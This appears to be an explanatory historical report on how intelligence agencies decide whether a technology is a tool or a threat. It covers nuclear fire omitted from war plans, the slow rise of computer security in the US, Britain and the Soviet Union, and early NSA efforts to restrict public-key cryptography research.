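# How intelligence agencies decide whether a new technology is a tool or a threat

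## What does it mean to treat a technology as a tool or a threat?

Intelligence and defence agencies collect secret information, judge what other states and armed groups may do, protect their own government's communications and forces, and sometimes act abroad in secret. When a new technology appears, they also have to decide whether to treat it as a tool, a threat or both. Their decision influences which companies and researchers the state regulates and who can check what the agencies do. Agencies have faced this decision with computers, cryptography, hacking and biology, and now face it with artificial intelligence.

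Officials of one government often disagree about the same technology. In the autumn of 1960, an American planning staff led by the commander of the Air Force's nuclear bombers produced the country's first unified plan for nuclear war, which counted only blast damage. George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, complained to President Eisenhower that the planners had "neglected thermal radiation, fires which will be caused by it and fall-out". Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, told his senior officers that there would certainly be "many firestorms", and Defense Secretary Thomas Gates thought the method might inflate the number of weapons required. The planning staff kept its method. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) presents the declassified papers of the dispute.

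Everyone in that dispute agreed that the bomb was a weapon, but they disagreed about what it did and therefore about how many the country needed.

### Who takes part, and who can check them

Collectors intercept messages and recruit informants, and a technology interests them if it opens a new source. Analysts write threat assessments, in which they judge what could cause harm, who could cause it and how likely it is. Defenders protect the government's own systems. Military commands want weapons and plans that will work when needed, and budget offices want to know what everything costs. The White House, or in Britain the cabinet, settles the disputes that reach it, though most do not. Legislators, who often know less than anyone else involved, approve the funding and pass the laws.

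One agency can do several of these jobs. The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, and Britain's GCHQ also does both. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits informants, writes assessments and carries out covert action. In the Soviet Union, the KGB spied abroad, policed dissent at home and guarded state ciphers under the Communist Party leadership. China's Ministry of State Security also combines foreign intelligence with domestic security under party control.

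So many people are involved that there is rarely a single decision. One person chooses what a test will measure, another chooses which targets go on a list, and each choice limits the next. Lynn Eden, in *Response to My Critics* (2006), judged that even presidential directives, which formally drive American nuclear war planning, leave the military a great deal of autonomy over how it calculates damage.

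Oversight means the rules and bodies used to monitor, limit or stop an activity. Some oversight comes from an agency's own lawyers and inspectors general, and some from elsewhere in the executive branch, such as White House staff or the Justice Department. In the United States, the Senate and the House have each had an intelligence committee since the late 1970s, and a special court has ruled on requests for national-security surveillance since 1978. But someone who can monitor an activity may not be able to stop it. In 1960, Kistiakowsky could visit the planners' headquarters, hear their briefings and report. Eisenhower told an aide that the report "frightened the devil out of me", but with two months left in office, he changed nothing.

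### Four frames

A frame is an organisation's settled way of describing a technology, and it shapes what the organisation's staff ask and measure. An agency treats a technology as an *instrument* when it sees something it can use, and its staff then ask how well the technology works and against whom. It treats the technology as a *rival's weapon* when it worries about what adversaries, criminals or terrorists may do with it, and its analysts then look for foreign programmes. It treats the technology as the state's *own weakness* when the state depends on it and it can fail or come under attack, and staff then focus on repairs and backups. It treats the technology as a *hazard in itself* when it can do harm that nobody intends, through accident, escape or loss of control. These four labels are a working classification coined for this report to compare cases decades apart. No agency uses them,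 and they don't come from any of the theories below.

A technology can be a tool and a threat at the same time. On 9 July 1962 the United States tested a 1.4-megaton bomb called Starfish Prime by exploding it 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the explosion caused damage the testers had not expected. *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2015) recounts that street lights went out in Honolulu, 800 nautical miles away, and that electrons from the explosion, trapped in the earth's radiation belts, ruined the Telstar 1 communications satellite within months. Once physicists understood the electromagnetic pulse that had put out the lights, it was clear that an enemy could use it too, and that American electronics were vulnerable.

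When the Defense Department planned attacks on others, it treated the electromagnetic pulse as a "bonus effect" and left it out of its calculations. But for its own forces, it spent two decades measuring how much of the pulse critical equipment could withstand. Nobody made a comparable effort for civilian power and telephone networks, and in 2001 Congress set up a commission to examine those as well.

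### Bureaucratic politics

Three bodies of theory help explain why an agency settles on one description of a technology over another. The political scientist Graham Allison developed the best known of them from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, first in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, and later in the book *Essence of Decision* (1971). In the paper, Allison rejected the picture of a government as one rational decision-maker and described it instead as a conglomerate of large organisations and political actors.

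According to this argument, an official's post brings a mission, a budget and subordinates who expect their chief to fight for them. It also determines which papers the official sees. Officials therefore see different sides of the same issue, hence the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit". None of them can impose a view alone, so they bargain, and the resulting policy may be one that nobody would have chosen. The argument implies that collectors will describe a new technology as a tool, while defenders will describe it as a source of weakness on their own side. It also implies that the stronger party's description will prevail, and that an agency will change its description when its duties or budget change.

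Service rivalry played a large part in the 1960 dispute. Burke regarded the new planning staff as an Air Force power play, and a method that called for more bombs suited the service that flew most of them. An earlier episode is more damning. In February 1957 Captain John Morse, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that a Pentagon study had found planners could reach the "desired destruction" with smaller weapons if they counted a bomb's total effects. According to Morse, the Pentagon had "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed every copy.

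Critics have objected, however, that officials' posts do not consistently predict their opinions. In the Cuban missile crisis, which Allison studied, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara at first held that the Soviet missiles hardly changed the military balance, and he favored a blockade while the chiefs of the armed services wanted to bomb. Kistiakowsky had no bombers or submarines to protect in 1960. Presidents also choose who takes part and can dismiss most of them, which makes it an odd sort of bargaining. And with enough players and interests to pick from, one can explain almost any outcome after the fact.

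### Securitization

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School, describes how an issue becomes a security matter through what people say. A speaker with authority declares that something people value, usually the state or the nation, faces a threat to its survival. The speaker insists that the matter is urgent and asks for measures that the ordinary rules forbid. If an audience accepts the claim, the issue leaves ordinary politics, and officials handle it quickly and may break normal legal and social rules. *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) stresses that on this view security is something speakers bring about rather than an objective condition they report.

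If this is right, new powers are likely to depend on how persuasively someone presents a danger rather than on how serious it is. Technicians will keep handling a grave danger that nobody dramatises, while a good advocate may win an emergency programme for a modest one.

Computers were a difficult case for the theory. The 1998 book treated the Pentagon's warnings about hackers as an attempt to establish a security threat, but gave them little weight because they had "no cascading effects on other security issues". Hansen and Nissenbaum thought events had made this judgement out of date, citing the 1996 presidential commission on critical infrastructure, the 2003 national cyberspace strategy and the NATO-backed defence centre that opened in Estonia in 2008. Myriam Dunn Cavelty's 2008 book on the same subject also analysed how such threats reach the political agenda.

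Hansen and Nissenbaum also described what they call technification, in which speakers present an issue as one that only technical experts can judge. The issue then looks politically neutral, and politicians and the public have little to say about it. This may matter more for oversight than open alarm does, because alarm at least draws attention to the actions officials use it to justify.

Persuasion can also partly succeed. In 2007 attackers flooded the websites of Estonia's president, parliament and two largest banks after the government moved a Soviet war memorial. Estonian officials spoke of terrorism and a national security situation, and newspapers abroad wrote of the first war in cyberspace. NATO allies did not treat the incident as an armed attack that would trigger the alliance's mutual-defence clause, partly because nobody could trace it to the Russian state and partly because the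 attackers had not attacked power or transport systems. But they sent specialists, and within a year NATO had a policy on cyber defence.

The theory is weakest on the audience. The 1998 book defines the audience only as "those the securitizing act attempts to convince", and in intelligence work that may be a handful of people with the right clearances. In March 1957, for example, Gerard Smith, who advised the State Department on atomic energy, heard his own Secretary of State doubt that nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union would cause tremendous destruction. Smith could not correct him on the spot because others in the room lacked clearance for atomic information. Some critics therefore study the daily routines of security professionals instead of speeches. The theory also deals only with threats, which I think is a larger gap for this subject, since an agency that wants to adopt a new listening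 device need not persuade the public of anything.

### Organisational frames and the missing fires

Eden's book *Whole World on Fire* (2004) is about those daily routines. *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire* (Hughes, 2006) quotes the book's definition of an organisational frame as the perspective from which an organisation decides "what counts as problems, how problems are represented", which strategies to use and what limits to place on a solution. Eden's frame is a way of working, unlike "framing" in psychology, which refers to people choosing differently when the same odds are described as a chance of survival or a risk of death.

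Over years, an organisation's history and goals lead it to recruit certain specialists, who turn what they know into routines such as tables, formulas and test procedures. The routines work well for the questions they were designed to answer, and that success brings money and more specialists of the same kind. Nobody collects data on questions outside the routines, and before long people cite the lack of data as proof that those questions can't be answered. Bakich, in a review of *Whole World on Fire*, adds that change is hardest where the consequences of being wrong are not immediately visible. Nuclear planning is an especially clear example, since no one has fought a nuclear war since 1945.

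By the early 1950s, Air Force intelligence analysts were giving targets a "vulnerability number", from which they could predict blast damage with considerable accuracy. *Whole World on Fire*, a summary from CISAC, the Stanford centre where Eden worked, traces this skill to the Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing. The analysts also knew that bombs start fires. A 1952 RAND study for the Air Force had estimated that a five-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm as far as four miles out. But the analysts believed that fire depended on too many things to be predictable, and they built no routine for calculating it. In a Nevada test on 17 March 1953, cameras filmed a wooden house flying apart in the blast wave. The testers had made the house highly fire-resistant so that they could measure the blast better.

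A calculation with invented figures shows how leaving out fire affected the plan. Suppose that planners want a 90 per cent chance of destroying a target, and that each weapon has a 60 per cent chance by blast alone. If the weapons work independently, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − 0.4ⁿ, which gives 84 per cent for two weapons and about 94 per cent for three, so the planners assign three. If fire raises the chance for each weapon to 90 per cent, one is enough. Every effect left out of the calculation makes each weapon look weaker and the list of required weapons longer. Burke similarly wrote that facilities at Hiroshima that could no longer operate at all would not have met the plan's standard for damage.

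Readers of the plan would not have noticed a gap either. It gave complete, precise percentages of targets destroyed, but these in effect counted the contribution of fire as zero, a value nobody believed. Eden tells of an officer who was presenting the war plan when someone in the audience asked how many people it would kill. "What we're talking about here is counter-military operations," the officer replied, and went on with the slides.

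Leaving out fire probably omitted much of the damage. In Eden's scenario, a 300-kiloton bomb over the Pentagon sets 40 to 65 square miles on fire, well beyond the area of severe blast damage. Eden's "very conservative estimate" is that mass fires double the damage from modern weapons. In 1983 the physicists Harold Brode and Richard Small, working for the Defense Nuclear Agency, argued that planners could predict fire about as reliably as blast. Brode's group spent the rest of the decade developing a method to combine the two. In the early 1990s Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, the deputy director of the planning staff, cancelled the research. "To my mind, fire is gravy," Colley said, meaning that it added to the destruction but didn't need to be measured.

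Zimmerman (2005), in a review of *Whole World on Fire*, found this much less strange than Eden did. Zimmerman argued that there was no reliable way to calculate mass fires before the 1980s, that weapons were scarce in the early years, and that officials under pressure used the method they had. Zimmerman saw ordinary inertia and accused Eden of alleging a conspiracy, a charge that is hard to reconcile with a book about routines. The two sides also disagree about Hiroshima. Zimmerman reads the wartime damage maps as showing that blast destroyed a far larger area than fire did, while Frankel and colleagues print a map on which the fire damage extends well beyond the blast damage.

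Frankel and colleagues accept that fire never entered the damage calculations, but they object that planners had every incentive to include it, because doing so would have increased the damage credited to each weapon. The Pentagon paid for years of work on a tool to predict fire damage, and the results were "all judged failures". Such doubts extended well beyond the Air Force. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, which reproduces a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, says that researchers had studied mass fires intensively but still had "no basis for estimating" how likely they were. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) still lists fire spread in cities, and how blast waves feed or extinguish flames, among the processes that models handle poorly.

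The sceptics have a point that the contribution of fire is hard to estimate precisely, but that does not justify counting it as zero. Frankel and colleagues themselves think it could be estimated statistically in a broad assessment. The practice has continued. A 2023 National Academies study, quoted by the news site Common Dreams, found that the Defense Department's models of nuclear war "focused on prompt effects and military objectives".

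### Telling the theories apart

The three accounts make different predictions when an agency's interests conflict with its habits. Suppose an agency takes on a new duty or loses part of its budget, so that counting some danger would now help it. If Allison is right, its description of the technology should change soon afterwards. If Eden is right, the description should stay the same until people with other training arrive and a new procedure goes into the manuals. If securitization is the better guide, little should happen until someone makes a case that an audience accepts, and then exceptional powers should follow quickly. Internal papers can also help distinguish interests from routine. Interests are probably the cause if staff made an estimate and their superiors suppressed it, while routine is more likely if nobody ever made one.

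The fire case gives mixed results on this test. The study that the Pentagon destroyed before 1957 seems to reflect interest, while the fireproofed house seems to reflect routine. Securitization explains little here, since hardly anyone made a public case about fire. The early 1990s are the most telling period, because arsenals were shrinking and planners with fewer warheads had good reason to count all the damage each one would do. Colley cancelled the research anyway, which favours Eden's account unless the prediction method really had failed. In that case, the cancellation was a defensible technical judgement. Britain and the Soviet Union would make the best comparison, since their planners dealt with the same physics in different organisations. Eden asked historians about the British and a few retired generals about the Russians, but never got a clear answer.

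## Why did the agencies that built early computers take so long to see them as a danger?

The record on computers, unlike the one on nuclear fire, covers Britain and the Soviet Union as well as the United States. Codebreakers paid for some of the first computers and used them for more than twenty years before any official body studied whether secrets were safe on a shared computer. Some of the people who ran the machines had seen the danger earlier, but most of the delay came after they spoke up, while officials worked out what to buy, what to forbid and who should be in charge.

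### Machines for breaking codes

By 1942 mathematicians at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, knew how to read the messages that German commanders enciphered on the Lorenz machine, but doing so took weeks. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, proposed an electronic machine with well over a thousand valves (vacuum tubes). The managers thought valves too unreliable but let him go ahead. Work began in March 1943, and the following January the first Colossus produced readable German on its first try. It cut the time needed from weeks to hours. Bletchley Park had ten of the machines by the end of the war. *Cryptology's Role in the Early Development of Computer Capabilities* (Boone and Hearn, 2015) calls Colossus the world's first large-scale electronic digital computer. The British destroyed eight of the ten soon after the war and kept the project secret until the 1970s.

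American liaison officers took the idea home. In October 1946 James Pendergrass and Howard Campaigne, who had both served at Bletchley Park, finished a classified paper that urged the Navy's codebreakers to adopt programmable computers. Other veterans of their unit had founded the company Engineering Research Associates that January. The Navy gave it a contract without competition, designated its plant a naval reserve base and stationed supervisors there. In 1950 the company delivered Atlas, which cost nearly $1 million and helped codebreakers attack wartime Soviet espionage messages.

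The NSA, founded in 1952, kept buying computers. According to *NSA's Key Role in Major Developments in Computer Science*, a declassified history by the NSA, listening posts were sending the agency 37 tons of intercepted material a month in the mid-1950s. A $3 million machine called Nomad failed to handle the load, so the agency ordered others. By 1968 it had more than 100 computers, covering five acres. The history compares them by memory, speed and cost, and mentions computer security once, in half a sentence about the 1980s. It treats computers almost entirely as tools, but a short in-house history written decades later is weak evidence of what the agency's engineers worried about at the time.

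### What changed when users shared a machine

For the first two decades, guards and locks protected a computer quite well, because a thief had to get into the room. Operators typically ran one job to the end before starting the next, and in between they could erase the memory and lock the tapes away. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), a study for the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's panel of scientific advisers, described the usual safeguards as "extensions of the traditional manual means of handling classified documents". This fits Eden's account of organisational routines well, since security officers had a procedure for paper that also worked for computers.

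Time-sharing put an end to this. A time-sharing computer works on one user's program for a fraction of a second, moves on to the next, and returns so quickly that each user seems to have the whole machine. Users sit at terminals, which may be in another city, connected by telephone line. Computers were very expensive, and sharing one among dozens of people cut the cost for each and spared them hours of waiting for results.

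Several people's programs and data are now in the same machine at once, so the operating system, the master program that runs the machine, has to keep a user with a low clearance out of a Top Secret file, because a locked door can't. It must establish who is at each terminal, confine each program to its own part of the memory and check every request for a file. One missed check exposes the file, and a user who can write programs can search for it. A programmer may also have left a hidden way in, called a trap door, while building the system.

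Testing also cannot prove that such a system is safe. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1979), the public edition of the same study, explained that operating systems were too large and complex to test exhaustively. As an invented example, suppose that a system's behaviour depends on 60 conditions, each of which can be on or off. An attacker needs to find only one combination that fails, but a tester would have to check all 2⁶⁰, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, which would take more than 36,000 years at a million per second.

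### From a conference session to a classified report

The NSA, the agency with the most computers, faced the problem of securing a shared machine early because it wanted one for itself. Its RYE system ran on UNIVAC computers and served terminals at the agency's Maryland headquarters and around the world, with controls on what each user could reach. Misa (2016), in *Computer Security Discourse at RAND, SDC, and NSA (1958-1970)*, traces the first public and official discussions of computer security partly to RYE and partly to the Q-32, a time-sharing system at the System Development Corporation, a RAND spin-off. The NSA therefore had some of the first people who knew how to defend a computer.

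Willis Ware, an engineer at RAND, knew RYE in detail. In his memoir, *RAND and the Information Evolution* (2008), he recalled that a few RAND colleagues had worried since the late 1950s about how much the country was coming to depend on computers that might not withstand an attack. In April 1967 he chaired a session on the subject at a large computing conference in Atlantic City, where Bernard Peters of the NSA was one of the speakers. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (1967), Ware raised the possibility that a foreign intelligence service might target a computer network. He also pointed out that the military and civilians had the same problem, which the military called security and civilians called privacy.

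The matter reached the Pentagon when a defence contractor in St Louis asked permission to let local businesses run jobs, from remote terminals, on a computer it used for classified work on a fighter aircraft. The computer was expensive, and the contractor wanted help paying for it. Security officers in the defence industry were also pressing for guidance. In June 1967 a Pentagon official asked the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funded much of the early work on time-sharing, to form a task force. Ware chaired it, and the CIA and the NSA both supplied members. Thomas Chittenden of the NSA rewrote the entire second draft of its report.

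The task force reported in February 1970. It concluded that existing technology could protect secrets in a "closed environment", where every user had a clearance and guards and shielding protected the terminals and lines, but not in an open one, where uncleared users worked at unprotected terminals. The task force advised against putting classified material on an open system unless the owner could accept a significant risk of accidental disclosure. One machine could safely alternate between the two environments. By that reasoning, the St Louis contractor could serve outside customers at some hours and do secret work at others, but not both at once.

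Security directives at the time prohibited shared systems of this kind, although government offices were buying more and more of them. Ware's task force also asked the Pentagon to relax the ban and let contractors and military centres run some, because designers would learn to secure them only through experience. Security officials had evidently seen a danger already and responded with the ban, but hardly anyone was working on how to make the systems safe.

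The report then went out marked Confidential, although it contained "no information not available in a well stocked technical library", according to a note on its cover. The stated reason was that readers might mistake the report for official policy, since government agencies had helped to write it. Yet Ware wrote in his covering memorandum that industry would eventually have to supply secure computers and that the report should circulate among industry groups and other government agencies. ARPA's successor declassified it in October 1975, and RAND reissued it for general readers in October 1979. Until then, Ware wrote in the new foreword, civil agencies and most of industry generally had no access to it.

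Secrecy therefore kept the findings from the companies that would have had to act on them. But it can't explain the whole delay. The conference papers had been public since 1967, and the armed services, which could read the report, still had no secure shared system ten years later.

### Break-ins by invitation

The armed services soon had direct evidence that shared systems were vulnerable. Around the time of the task force, ARPA had a RAND team try to break into the installation whose owners had asked to mix their work. The owners knew about the attempt, and the team got in. According to Ware, the team then offered to put a message on every terminal, crash the system or just inform the installation, and ARPA chose the last option.

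The Air Force ran its own security tests, often with what it called tiger teams. In 1974 Paul Karger and Roger Schell published an evaluation of Multics, a time-sharing system whose designers had made security a goal from the start. They found exploitable weaknesses in its hardware, its software and the procedures around it, but still judged it considerably better than other systems of the time. Aldrich and Work, in *Project Spaceman*, summarise Schell's later view that the ease of these break-ins hid how serious the problem was. The testers had mostly looked for accidental flaws, but an enemy could plant a deliberate one during manufacture, design it to escape detection and leave it dormant for years.

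The tests were strong evidence of weakness, because each successful break-in showed that a hole existed. But they were not evidence that the Soviet Union or anyone else was breaking in. A budget officer could accept every result and still point out that nobody had reported a loss, much as nuclear planners could ignore fire damage because no war had shown they were wrong.

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the Air Force responded to the evidence. In 1972 a panel led by James Anderson and Ted Glaser, both veterans of Ware's task force, estimated that the lack of secure shared systems was costing $100 million a year. The panel proposed building such a system around a small component that would check every request for information, be protected from tampering and be simple enough to analyse completely. Schell, then an Air Force major, started a project to rebuild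 Multics that way. Some senior Air Force executives believed industry would solve any problem worth solving, and the project never received full funding. It ended in 1976 with the redesign barely begun.

The Pentagon then switched to publishing criteria and grading ordinary commercial products that companies submitted. Steve Walker, the official in charge, considered putting the grading centre in the government's civilian standards bureau, but in 1981 it went to the NSA, with Schell as deputy director. The criteria, known as the Orange Book, appeared in August 1983. They had some effect at the lower grades, where most big manufacturers eventually had their operating systems assessed. Very few products qualified for the upper grades, which the Anderson panel's design had inspired. By 1990 it was clear that commercial customers would not use the strict controls, and the Navy had found in a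 trial that an email system built on them was almost unusable.

From about 1972 the Air Force and the NSA had capable people who described the weakness accurately and spent money on it, so ignorance does not fully explain the delay. The agencies faced a hard technical problem, and they were trying to influence manufacturers for whom the government was one customer among many.

### Britain tests its own mainframes

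British officials came to the problem a few years later and had a different relationship with the manufacturer. The government had arranged and subsidised the merger of British computer firms that formed International Computers Limited (ICL), and most departments had to buy from ICL. GCHQ was one of the few allowed to buy IBM machines, and it did most of its large-scale work on American equipment. It had little to do with ICL and, as Aldrich and Work argue, in effect left mainstream computer security to the Ministry of Defence and the Home Office. The NSA and GCHQ had similar duties and expertise, but the NSA took on the grading of commercial computers in 1981, while GCHQ's security arm had a comparable scheme only by the late 1980s. Allison's theory explains the delay fairly easily, since ICL's weaknesses in the 1970s were other departments' problem.

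In the mid-1970s the Ministry of Defence opened a large computer centre called Bureau West, near Devizes in Wiltshire, which used ICL's new 2900 range of computers. MI5, the domestic security service, was moving its registry to the same range. Peter Nutter, the director of Bureau West, organised tiger teams to attack it. His main difficulty was finding people, because nearly everyone with the skills was busy installing the computers that needed testing. Over two years the testers read program code and staged realistic attacks on a strengthened version of the machine. Nutter had the final reports ready by April 1978.

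To the team's surprise, the operating system held up well. Tom Parker, who led security work at ICL, later wrote that the attackers had failed to achieve their main objectives. But the organisers had put several known defects off limits, and protecting other weak points depended on strict rules for staff. ICL was also selling the machine, the department that ran the test had already bought it, and the government was paying to keep the company in business. Schell held that manufacturers and their customers both had reasons to be optimistic about security, and nearly everyone involved in this test belonged to one of those groups. The results still had practical value, because ICL repaired some of the defects and later sold a high-security version.

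Nutter was more worried about two problems that an outside attack could not settle. One was keeping material of different classifications on one machine, which Ware's task force had also studied. The other was the "sleeper", a hidden flaw that somebody might plant while writing the software. Bureau West thought the security services should judge how likely that was, and by August 1976 it had asked MI5 for help. Officials disagreed over whether MI5 or anyone else could find a sleeper. Some argued that the system was so intricate that a spy would need accomplices and deep knowledge to get anything useful from one.

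British oversight stayed within the executive. In 1982, after the exposure of Geoffrey Prime, a Soviet spy at GCHQ, the government strengthened a Cabinet committee of officials on the security of electronic information. Margaret Thatcher questioned the members' technical qualifications one by one. When the Cabinet Secretary tried to reassure her, she replied, "my doubts remain". The government then added a computer consultant to the committee.

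### A film, a directive and a statute

In the United States, President Ronald Reagan took up the question after watching the film *WarGames* at Camp David the weekend it was released in June 1983. In the film, whose writers had consulted Willis Ware, a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen. Vessey replied a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought.

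Fifteen months later, in September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which made the director of the NSA the "national manager" for the security of government telecommunications and computers. The directive covered not only classified material but also sensitive unclassified information, much of which was held by civilian departments.

Pentagon officials had already begun putting the NSA in charge before Reagan asked his question. The NSA had housed the grading centre since 1981, and the first public draft of the Orange Book came out in May 1982, a year before the film. Reagan's question probably explains the timing and his personal interest, but it did not create the policy. The episode therefore fits securitization theory less closely than it first appears to, even though it had a vivid danger, a powerful audience and new authority for a secret agency.

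Supporters of the NSA's role argued that nobody else in government knew as much about computer security. Ware (1987), in *Computer Security Policy Issues*, also made a technical argument for common rules, concluding that the defence and commercial worlds would need uniform safeguards. Opponents objected to letting an eavesdropping agency under military command set rules for civilian records, and some already distrusted the NSA after disputes over public cryptography.

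The administration then gave its critics stronger grounds for complaint. In October 1986 John Poindexter, the national security adviser, signed a policy that widened the definition of "sensitive" information to cover government interests far removed from defence, such as the economy and agriculture. Officials also visited commercial database companies to ask about foreign customers. Librarians, civil liberties groups and the companies protested, and Representative Jack Brooks of Texas, who chaired the House committee overseeing government operations, held hearings. The White House withdrew Poindexter's policy in March 1987.

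Congress passed the Computer Security Act at the end of that year, and Reagan signed it on 8 January 1988. The act gave the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, the job of writing security standards for unclassified federal computers. The bureau was to draw on the NSA's technical advice, and classified systems and some military ones stayed outside its authority. Federal agencies had to identify their sensitive systems, write plans to protect them and train their staff.

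Almost 21 years had passed since the Atlantic City session, and nearly 18 since the task force's report. The wait was closer to thirty years if counted from the RAND conversations of the late 1950s, though few computers had remote users then. An October 1984 law had already made it a crime to break into certain computers, but it did not require anyone to build or run a safer machine.

Congress acted much faster on the privacy side of the same problem. In the early 1970s Elliot Richardson, the secretary of health, education and welfare, appointed a committee on the personal data that government computers held, and Ware became its chair. Its proposals led to the Privacy Act of 1974, as Ware recounted in an interview with Walden, in *Willis H. Ware*. The law, which among other things required federal agencies to safeguard the personal records they kept, came less than eight years after the conference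 session. It helped that the committee worked openly, published its findings and took up a harm that voters could easily imagine. Watergate also helped, since by 1974 Congress was eager to restrain the executive. Even so, the comparison suggests that the defence community delayed repairs by discussing the weakness in private, because the legislators who could have ordered them heard little about it until they were fighting over who should be in charge.

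### Soviet cybernetics

The Soviet armed forces most wanted computers just when the ideas behind computing were officially condemned. In the early 1950s Soviet newspapers and philosophers attacked cybernetics, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener's name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and a 1954 philosophical dictionary called it a reactionary pseudoscience. Slava Gerovitch's history *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002) shows that Soviet engineers were building computers for military work throughout the campaign. They described the machines as calculators and avoided comparing them with brains.

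Anatoly Kitov, an army officer, read Wiener's book in the library of a secret design bureau, where the ban on it did not apply. In 1955, after Stalin's death, Kitov and two mathematicians published a defence of cybernetics in the country's leading philosophy journal. By 1961 the Communist Party had written cybernetics into its programme.

Ideology determined what Soviet scientists could say in public, and probably slowed civilian use of computers. It had much less influence on organisations that urgently needed the technology, and those organisations later helped to change the doctrine. But when Kitov proposed in 1959 that civilian planners share a network of military computer centres, an idea similar to the St Louis contractor's, the military refused. By then nobody objected to cybernetics on principle, but the generals did not want civilians using their machines. Kitov lost his army post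 and his party membership over the proposal.

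## What happened when outsiders gained the agencies' own tool?

Soviet generals could keep civilians off military computers because they owned the machines, but nobody could own the mathematics of encryption. Until the 1970s, governments were almost the only serious users of encryption, and in the United States the NSA had most of the expertise. It protected American messages with good ciphers and read other countries' messages partly because their ciphers were poor. Once university researchers began to publish strong methods, NSA officials saw the same mathematics as a weapon that rivals could use.

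### Agreeing on a secret in public

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, usually a long secret number, can read it. In traditional systems, sender and receiver use the same key, so someone has to deliver it beforehand. Couriers can do this for an embassy but not for a bank with a million customers.

In *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University showed how two people could agree on a key while an eavesdropper listened to everything they sent. In a small example, Alice and Bob openly choose the numbers 3 and 17. Alice secretly picks 6, raises 3 to that power, divides by 17 and sends Bob the remainder, 15. Bob secretly picks 7, does the same and sends Alice 11. Alice then raises 11 to the power 6, Bob raises 15 to the power 7, and after dividing by 17 both get a remainder of 8, which is their key. An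 eavesdropper has to work back from 15 or 11 to a secret number. This is easy here, but with numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody has published a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer.

In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised another public-key system, RSA. Each user publishes one key that anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps secret a second key that unlocks it. Its security depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its prime factors.

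GCHQ staff had found all this earlier. James Ellis proposed the idea by 1970, and by 1974 Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson had helped turn it into working methods, which GCHQ called "non-secret encryption", according to *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, an NSA biography. GCHQ disclosed the work only in 1997, as NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* notes, so banks and companies got nothing from it. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), drawing on a declassified agency history, recounts that the NSA regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, although it acknowledged that they had found it without secret material.

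### The letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a conference on the subject. Meyer warned that publishing articles on encryption could violate arms export rules, and called the methods "modern weapons technologies". He gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) that Meyer had acted on his own. But he had already been arguing inside the agency for using the export rules this way, and his superiors were looking for ways to stop publication.

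Stanford's lawyer thought publishing was legal but warned Hellman that the university could not go to jail for him. At the conference that October, Hellman presented two students' papers himself because a prosecution would have been harder on the students. They stood beside him on stage while he spoke. The government took no action.

The US government acted against inventors under a 1951 law, which lets the Patent Office forbid them to disclose an invention if a defence agency believes that disclosure would harm national security. In 1978 George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device and faced up to two years in prison if he described it. The Patent Office did not tell him why it had issued the order, when it would end or how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received an order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. After protests and wide press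 coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June and the engineers' in October, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982).

Admiral Bobby Ray Inman became director of the NSA just as Meyer sent his letter. A panel of senior staff gave him three options: do nothing, ask Congress for new powers, or seek voluntary cooperation. Those who favoured doing nothing feared that a public argument would prompt foreign governments to buy better ciphers. Inman first tried legislation. His lawyers drafted a bill that would have let a new board restrict sensitive information for up to five years, with prison for violators. The bill made no progress because Congress and the Carter administration wanted fewer Pentagon controls on trade and research.

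Inman then turned to persuasion, and in January 1979 he gave the first public speech by an NSA director. A study group of academics, with the NSA's general counsel as a member, rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It proposed a voluntary system instead, with no obligation to comply. Authors would send papers to the NSA when they sent them to a journal, and could take a disagreement to a five-member panel, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.

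By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and in both cases everyone accepted the solution. Wallerstein reports that the agency still feared a "blockbuster" paper would get past it. Rivest's work on RSA already had. NSA staff had reviewed and approved the application for the grant that funded it, because the wording was too general for them to see what he might find.

### Inman's case and the scientists' reply

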